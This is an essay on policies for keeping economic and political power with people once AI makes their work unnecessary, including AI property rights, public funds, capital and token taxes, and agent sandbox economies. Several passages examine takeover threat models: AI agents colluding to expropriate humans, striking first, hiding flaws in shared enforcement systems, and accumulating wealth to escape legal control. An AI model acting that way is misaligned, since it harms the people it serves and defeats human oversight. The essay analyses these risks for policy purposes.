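Conquerors have often left much of the old order in place. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. When the Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture, their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and collect taxes from them instead. But in each case the conquered people were useful, as administrators or taxpayers. These examples are therefore better evidence for Salib and Goldstein's view that trade keeps the peace than for Assadi's view that idle owners would be safe.

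### The conditions for Assadi's argument

The convention can protect people only if no AI system can do without everyone else. Assadi's argument therefore depends on gradual progress, with agents spending years working within human law before they surpass people at everything. The main threat is AI that improves itself faster and faster. Economists who model this ask how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress can speed up without new chips. Assadi thinks past data make this about as likely as not. But past researchers also had ever more chips and data, so he puts the chance of runaway self-improvement at 5–10%. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

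His argument also requires many different AI agents. Salib and Goldstein point out that the first AI system with human-level abilities might exist in millions of copies with identical goals, which could act as one. If so, the copies would have no reason to fear each other, and their number would not protect human property.

The third condition is that agents can't coordinate perfectly. Otherwise, they could agree to rob humans and still trust one another. Some researchers expect AI systems to prove their intentions by sharing their code, or to build a new system together that enforces their agreements. Assadi doubts that these methods would remove all mistrust, because neural networks are hard to interpret and one side could hide a flaw in the shared system. But agents would not need perfect trust to agree on a rule as simple as "property is for AI agents only".

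Assadi replies that denying agents rights would naturally divide humans and AI into opposing sides, as slavery divided people in Haiti, where the victorious former slaves massacred the remaining French in 1804. If agents could own property, he expects that mixed groups of people and agents would compete with each other instead. That is plausible as long as people still contribute something to these groups.

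Assadi told AXRP that the risk of a disaster such as human extinction might be 5–10% with property rights for AI, and perhaps twice that without them. These are personal guesses, but even he does not expect property rights to remove the danger.

### Who would build an agent that keeps its pay?

Filan has also suggested that property rights for AI might amount to a hidden pause on AI development, since no company would spend billions on a system that could keep its own wages. Assadi answers that companies would build agents that wanted to hand over most of their pay, and so would have a strong commercial reason to solve alignment. The law could also entitle a company to a fixed share of what its agents earned.

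Filan objected that a company able to make an agent give away its wages could probably make it do anything else, and then nobody would need property rights for protection. Assadi agreed this would be true if alignment were certain to last, but he expects agents' values to drift as newer systems replace older ones. He wants the property system in place before that happens.

### A company for AI agents to run

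A law that gave AI agents property rights would have to specify who the owner was. An agent might make many copies of itself for one job, hire systems made by other companies, and delete half of them an hour later. If one of them broke into someone else's network, a court would not know which to fine. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose solving this with a special kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp.

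An A-corp would be a legal person owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. Everything it did would need a secure digital certificate, and a contract or payment made without one would have no legal effect. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100 on data. Any action would then be legally traceable to a company with assets to lose, and through the company to its human owners.

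Arbel and colleagues expect the agents to organise themselves. The manager would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve its goals, so it would share control only with agents with the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. The survivors would behave like single agents with stable aims, and fines would deter them. Companies would probably not adopt the structure voluntarily, so governments would have to require it.

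Under the proposal, humans remain the ultimate owners. If they can withdraw the A-corp's money whenever they like, the agents have little to lose, so fines do little to deter them from breaking the law. If the owners can't withdraw it, the agents have something close to property of their own, and the humans' ownership becomes a formality. Letting owners take a fixed share of the profits each year might be a workable compromise.

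### The cost in wealth

The main objection to all these proposals is that they would let AI agents grow rich. If agents could keep wages and invest them, their share of the world's wealth could overtake people's within decades, even if people spent nothing. The agents could also buy weapons, political influence, or the computing power to become more capable. Assadi said on AXRP that AI systems would come to control most property no matter what people did. But agents that can't legally own anything can't build up wealth of their own unless the law breaks down.

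Salib and Goldstein answer that rights matter only for AI systems of moderate power. Weaker systems are no threat with or without property, and a system that could defeat humanity without loss to itself would ignore the law. For moderately powerful systems, they argue, conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. They admit that delay could be harmful, because people might have some chance against a moderately powerful system but none against the one it became after years of saving and investing.

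Suppose people would win an early conflict with AI systems half the time but always lose a later one. If conflict is certain without AI property rights, people have a 50% chance of losing everything, and granting rights is safer as long as the chance of a later conflict is below 50%. If the chance of conflict without rights is only 10%, people have a 5% chance of losing everything, and granting rights is safer only if the chance of a later conflict is below 5%. The case for rights is therefore strong if AI systems will soon be impossible to control, but much weaker if owners can control them in other ways.

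Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights and deny agents any right to privacy or to unlimited copying. The law could forbid agents from improving themselves without human oversight, buying weapons or investing in political influence, and could require them to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would have to reflect how much power the agent gained from an offence, because the offence might do no immediate harm. Courts could at least fine an agent that owned property, which is impossible now. But they would have to enforce these duties against agents that were becoming richer and more capable. Parliament took decades to bring the East India Company under control, even though humans ran it.

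Peace would not guarantee people any particular share of resources. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. If the AI systems' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from fighting and humans only 8%. A peaceful settlement would still be possible, but humans could get no more than 28% from it. As agents grew stronger, they could demand a larger share without going to war.

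Granting property rights to agents would also be hard to reverse. If people decided after 20 years that it had been a mistake, taking the property back would be expropriation. The agents would again have reason to strike first, and they could use 20 years of savings to do so.

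## What could keep control with people once their work is not needed?

Property rights for AI agents are meant to give the agents a reason to leave people alone. Most other proposals rely on governments, which would share out the income from machines, limit how much anyone could own, or restrict what AI agents could buy. These policies work only if governments keep enforcing them when they no longer need the people who benefit.

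### A dividend that a government can cancel

Suppose a government promises to pay every citizen $10,000 a year, which is half the profits of AI companies. While most people still have jobs, they can respond to a cancelled dividend by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to serve in the army. If this would cost the government $12,000 per citizen, cancelling the dividend would leave it $2,000 per citizen worse off. Once machines take over the work, the same protest costs the government only $500 per citizen, so it would gain $9,500 per citizen by cancelling the dividend, even though the law has not changed.

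Economists call this a commitment problem, in which someone makes a promise that they will later have reason to break and nobody can hold them to it. A measure solves the problem only if it would still hold when the people it protects can no longer strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve. Votes, courts or a constitution might keep it in place, but these also need officials and soldiers, or perhaps machines, that obey them. No law can ensure this by its wording alone, though some laws would be much harder to cancel than others.

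### Land limits and public funds

In James Harrington's *Oceana*, nobody may acquire land that brings in more than £2,000 a year, and a father with a larger estate has to divide it among his sons. Harrington put the income from all the country's land at about £10 million a year, so at least 5,000 people would always own it. He thought that nobody would then have both the wish and the strength to overturn the arrangement. But the owners' strength came from tenants and soldiers who depended on their land. The owners of 5,000 automated estates would have no such tenants or soldiers, and a limit on land would not stop anyone from buying up computer chips.

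Alaska has tried something close to the promised dividend. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, which was worth $83 billion in 2025. The state can't spend the principal without another amendment. Since 1982 it has also paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. An ordinary law set the formula for the amount, which took 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years and divided half of that equally.

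In 2016 the Alaska legislature approved $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. One serving and two former legislators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but its income is ordinary state money, so the legislature has to approve each year's dividend and the governor can veto it. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes a plaintiff, Senator Bill Wielechowski, who complained that the legislature and the governor could now ignore the dividend law.

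They have largely done so. The table draws on the Juneau Empire's report, Bohrer's *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund* (2025), the Juneau Independent, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

| Year | Dividend paid | Dividend under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | over $2,000 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | over $3,650 |

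After inflation, Alaska's 2025 dividend was the lowest ever, according to the Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*. The Alaska Permanent Fund is now the main source of the state's unrestricted revenue (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026), so the dividend competes with schools and everything else in the budget. In 2026 a committee voted 6–5 for the full amount, but its leaders called the payout implausible.

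Alaskans elected the politicians who cut the dividend, and many may have preferred better schools to larger cheques. The drafters of Alaska's constitution had called earmarked revenue "a fiscal evil" because it stops later legislatures from choosing their priorities. A promise that no government can cancel also binds voters who want something else. Still, politicians set aside the dividend formula, which was in ordinary law, even though hundreds of thousands of voters received the cheques, while the constitution has protected the fund's principal for fifty years.

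Norway distributes money from its fund through public spending rather than a dividend. The fund held just under 21,300 billion kroner at the end of 2025, according to the Norwegian government's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund*, which the Shepparton News puts at about $385,000 per person. A guideline limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation, about 3% a year. The government plans to spend 2.7%, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026), and estimates that this pays for roughly 27% of the budget.

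A majority in parliament could drop the guideline at any time, but successive governments have kept it. Norway still taxes its citizens' work, though, so it also hasn't tested whether the guideline would last once that work is not needed. The fund invests only abroad, including $199 billion in US government debt, so it would depend on foreign governments continuing to honour its claims.

### Stakes in AI companies

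In June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

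The payments would be less secure than that suggests. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year but forbids the fund from selling stock. The money would have to come from dividends, but many AI companies make no profit, and listed American companies on average pay out less than 2% of their value a year. Since Congress would appropriate the money every year, a later Congress could also cut the payments, as Alaska's politicians did.

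The bill also tries to give the public a say in what the companies do. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. That could work well as long as elections work. But a president who no longer needed the public and had a compliant Senate could fill the commission with allies and gain half the votes in every large AI company.

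Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has reportedly suggested a much smaller transfer, in which each leading AI company would give the US government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A 5% shareholder receives income but rarely decides anything. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation. A government that shares in their profits would have a reason to regulate them lightly.

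Larger public stakes in AI companies are popular. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported making the companies give half their stock to a public fund. However, Roll Call described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

Which assets a fund holds also matters. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare the main proposals and conclude that only those that share the income from physical capital, such as chips and robots, are likely to reduce inequality for long. Software costs almost nothing to copy but needs hardware to run on, so as software becomes plentiful, hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all the income. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either "universal basic capital", which gives everyone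 assets, or a basic income that is funded by a tax on capital income and rises with that income.

Their framework compares effects on inequality but does not cover whether a government would keep the policy. Basic capital is harder to cancel than a basic income, because a government can end a basic income by stopping payments but would have to take basic capital from millions of named owners, and courts usually protect property more strongly than benefits.

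### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel think a steep, progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to stop wealth from concentrating without limit. They accept that the tax would slow growth by discouraging saving, on which growth in an automated economy would depend. A flat tax on consumption, with revenue shared equally, could avoid this slowdown but would leave few people owning the machines. If the aim were only to share income, they argue, the state might as well own all the capital and send people money. Citizens would then be in much the same position as those of the Gulf monarchies.

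One proposal is to tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. A tax on inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on what people plan to spend themselves.

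The main difficulty is that capital can move. Investors can let a factory wear out and build the next one in another country, without shipping anything abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all her returns into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she needs more than eight years to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one, but if it earns 100%, she needs only about seven months. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so they could go almost anywhere, including the open sea or space, where no country has jurisdiction.

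Governments could agree on a common tax and punish countries that undercut it. In 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American clients. Trammell and Patel doubt that this would work on a tax haven full of robots, because the haven might soon have a larger economy, and perhaps a stronger army, than the countries trying to punish it. Natural resources such as land can't be moved to a tax haven, but they earn only about 5% of the world's income, which for now limits what a tax on them could raise.

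California has already seen wealth leave ahead of a proposed tax. Proposition 40, which went to voters in November 2026, proposed a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth. Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, counts six departures among 214 billionaires, but researchers at the Hoover Institution calculate that those six took $536 billion, nearly 30% of the wealth the state meant to tax. The measure covered anyone who lived in California at the start of 2026, a rule the California Budget Center describes as an attempt to limit flight. The six left before that date, much as the investor in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model takes her money out before an announced tax begins. Moving to another state is far easier than moving to another country, so a national tax would probably drive away less wealth.

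Taxing the use of AI is attractive because customers are harder to move than factories. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. With a 10% tax, the Greek government would collect ten cents when someone in Greece bought $1 worth of tokens, wherever the model ran. Even countries without AI companies could collect the tax. Businesses that use AI to make something else would not pay it.

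Companies that rent out computing power would check the token counts. If that failed, the tax office would charge an average rate for the type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues call the first two methods unsolved problems. A company that ran its own copy of a freely available model could avoid the checks altogether.

They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because a more efficient model needs fewer operations to produce the same text, which would shrink the revenue. But their surcharge is a percentage of the price, so if efficiency halves the price of a token, it also halves the tax on it. Revenue would then hold up only if people used much more AI.

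A token tax would also do nothing by itself to keep a government dependent on its citizens. Like oil revenue, it would let the government fund itself without taxing their work. The government would still need them as customers, but if they lived on public payments, it would be taxing money it had just given them.

### Making rich owners spend

Trammell and Patel also suggest extending the payout rule for foundations to individuals. Everyone would have to spend at least a certain fraction of their wealth, each year or over a lifetime, so that the wealth of the thriftiest could not outgrow everyone else's.

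The fraction of wealth that owners must spend each year would have to change with returns. Suppose capital earns 50% a year and total wealth grows by 40%. An owner who starts the year with 100 and has to spend 5 ends it with 145, while an average fortune of the same size grows to 140. At that rate, her share of all wealth doubles in about 20 years. To keep her share from growing, the rule would have to require her to spend 10, or a fifth of her returns.

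The rule would also need a definition of spending. Trammell and Patel note that owners might spend on something close to investment, such as research. They might also buy newspapers, fund election campaigns or hire guards, and the rule would then turn wealth into influence faster. Owners who broke the rule would lose the unspent money, so it amounts to a 100% tax on saving above some level, which only a state stronger than its richest residents could collect.

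If the rich had to spend a minimum amount, people with little might need a spending limit instead, so that they didn't use up assets their families would depend on forever. A government would find the limit easier to enforce, and could end up restricting the poor while the rich ignored the minimum.

### A separate economy for AI agents

Governments could limit AI agents' access to the human economy instead of limiting what owners accumulate. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. In the paper's terms, the sandbox is permeable to the extent that events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa.

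AI agents might use a currency of their own. Suppose two people's assistants are trying to book the same hotel room. One could give up the room in return for some of this currency, then spend it later on a booking that matters more to its user. People could supervise the points where agents exchange the currency for dollars, so a crash among the agents would be less likely to spread to the human economy. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading caused the US stock market to collapse suddenly, faster than people could react. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards in place before agents start trading.

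"Virtual Agent Economies" argues that the wall between the agent economy and the human one will probably be porous. A completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents are valuable only if they can book real rooms and buy real goods. No single company or government can decide how tight the wall is, because that depends on what everyone else allows, and agents that could trade freely would have an advantage over those that couldn't. The paper suggests that the world is drifting towards a large and very permeable agent economy that nobody designed.

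Even a tight wall would protect better against accidents than against a slow loss of control. Agents inside it would still run on electricity and chips from outside, so their owners would still compete with other people for land and energy. Better agents would also win better deals for their users. The wall would, however, let people intervene at the exchange by limiting how much agents bought from the human economy. This control passes the test only as long as people, not other agents, operate the exchange.

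### Power from the ability to disrupt

Garfinkel and others expect democracy to weaken when people's work stops mattering. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to steer technology so that production always needs labour, because the reward for replacing the last workers would keep growing. They argue instead that people who can do enough damage can still demand a say. They compare this to exercise. Physical work once kept people fit, and when it disappeared, some people started going to the gym. A society could likewise deliberately maintain a power that ordinary people used to get from their jobs.

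The threat of damage by citizens could in principle still give people power once their work is not needed, because it does not rely on labour, taxes or military service. How much they could get from it depends on what it would cost the government to remove the threat. Suppose citizens could do damage worth 200 a year. The state would pay them up to 200 a year to prevent it. If surveillance could stop them for 50 a year, the state would pay them no more than 50.

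A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, expects revolts to become easier to suppress, leaving limited time in which one could succeed. Predictive policing could find dissent before it became organised, AI systems would coordinate better than rebels, and data centres in orbit would be much harder to attack than people are.

Another danger is that one person acting alone could release an engineered virus, and nobody could call it back. A strike, by contrast, needs thousands of people to agree, and they can call it off when they get what they want. If one adult in ten million were willing to release such a virus, a world with six billion adults would contain 600 such people. Trammell and Patel hope for a less dangerous kind of power, but they do not describe one.

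A safer version would let people withhold something rather than destroy it, and only when many of them agreed. For example, every large data centre could need a licence that expired each year unless a randomly chosen assembly of citizens renewed it. Citizens could then stop the machines by not acting, much as a government can end a dividend by not paying it. The rule would still depend on who controlled the power switches, and a government with automated police might seize them.

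### Acting early or waiting

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose their incentive to do so. They also suggest starting it only once AI has transformed economic growth, to answer the objection that it would hold back innovation. Governments could do both by passing a law now that takes effect when AI profits reach some threshold. But nobody would receive money from the law during the transition, and Alaska's formula did not last even though it had regular recipients to defend it.

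There are good reasons to wait. Nobody can yet count tokens reliably, and a one-time tax on today's largest AI companies could miss the ones that matter most in twenty years. Rules that are hard to change can also preserve mistakes, as the deeds of Islamic endowments did.

The case for acting early is that people may have less bargaining power later. Suppose a public fund costs people 1% of their income whether or not they need it, the chance of full automation is 20%, and in half of those cases voters would by then be too weak to create a fund. Waiting saves the 1% but leaves a 10% chance of needing a fund and not having one. Acting early is then worthwhile if lacking a fund when it is needed would cost people more than 10% of their income, or more than 20% if a fund created early would survive only half the time. People with no other income would lose far more than either amount.

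How early to act depends on the measure. Voters could write the ownership of a fund into a constitution now, as Alaskans did in 1976, and leave the size of the payouts to later governments. Governments can set tax rates later, when there is more to tax. An international agreement on taxing capital has to come before any one country has attracted enough machines to ignore the others, and nobody knows when that might happen.
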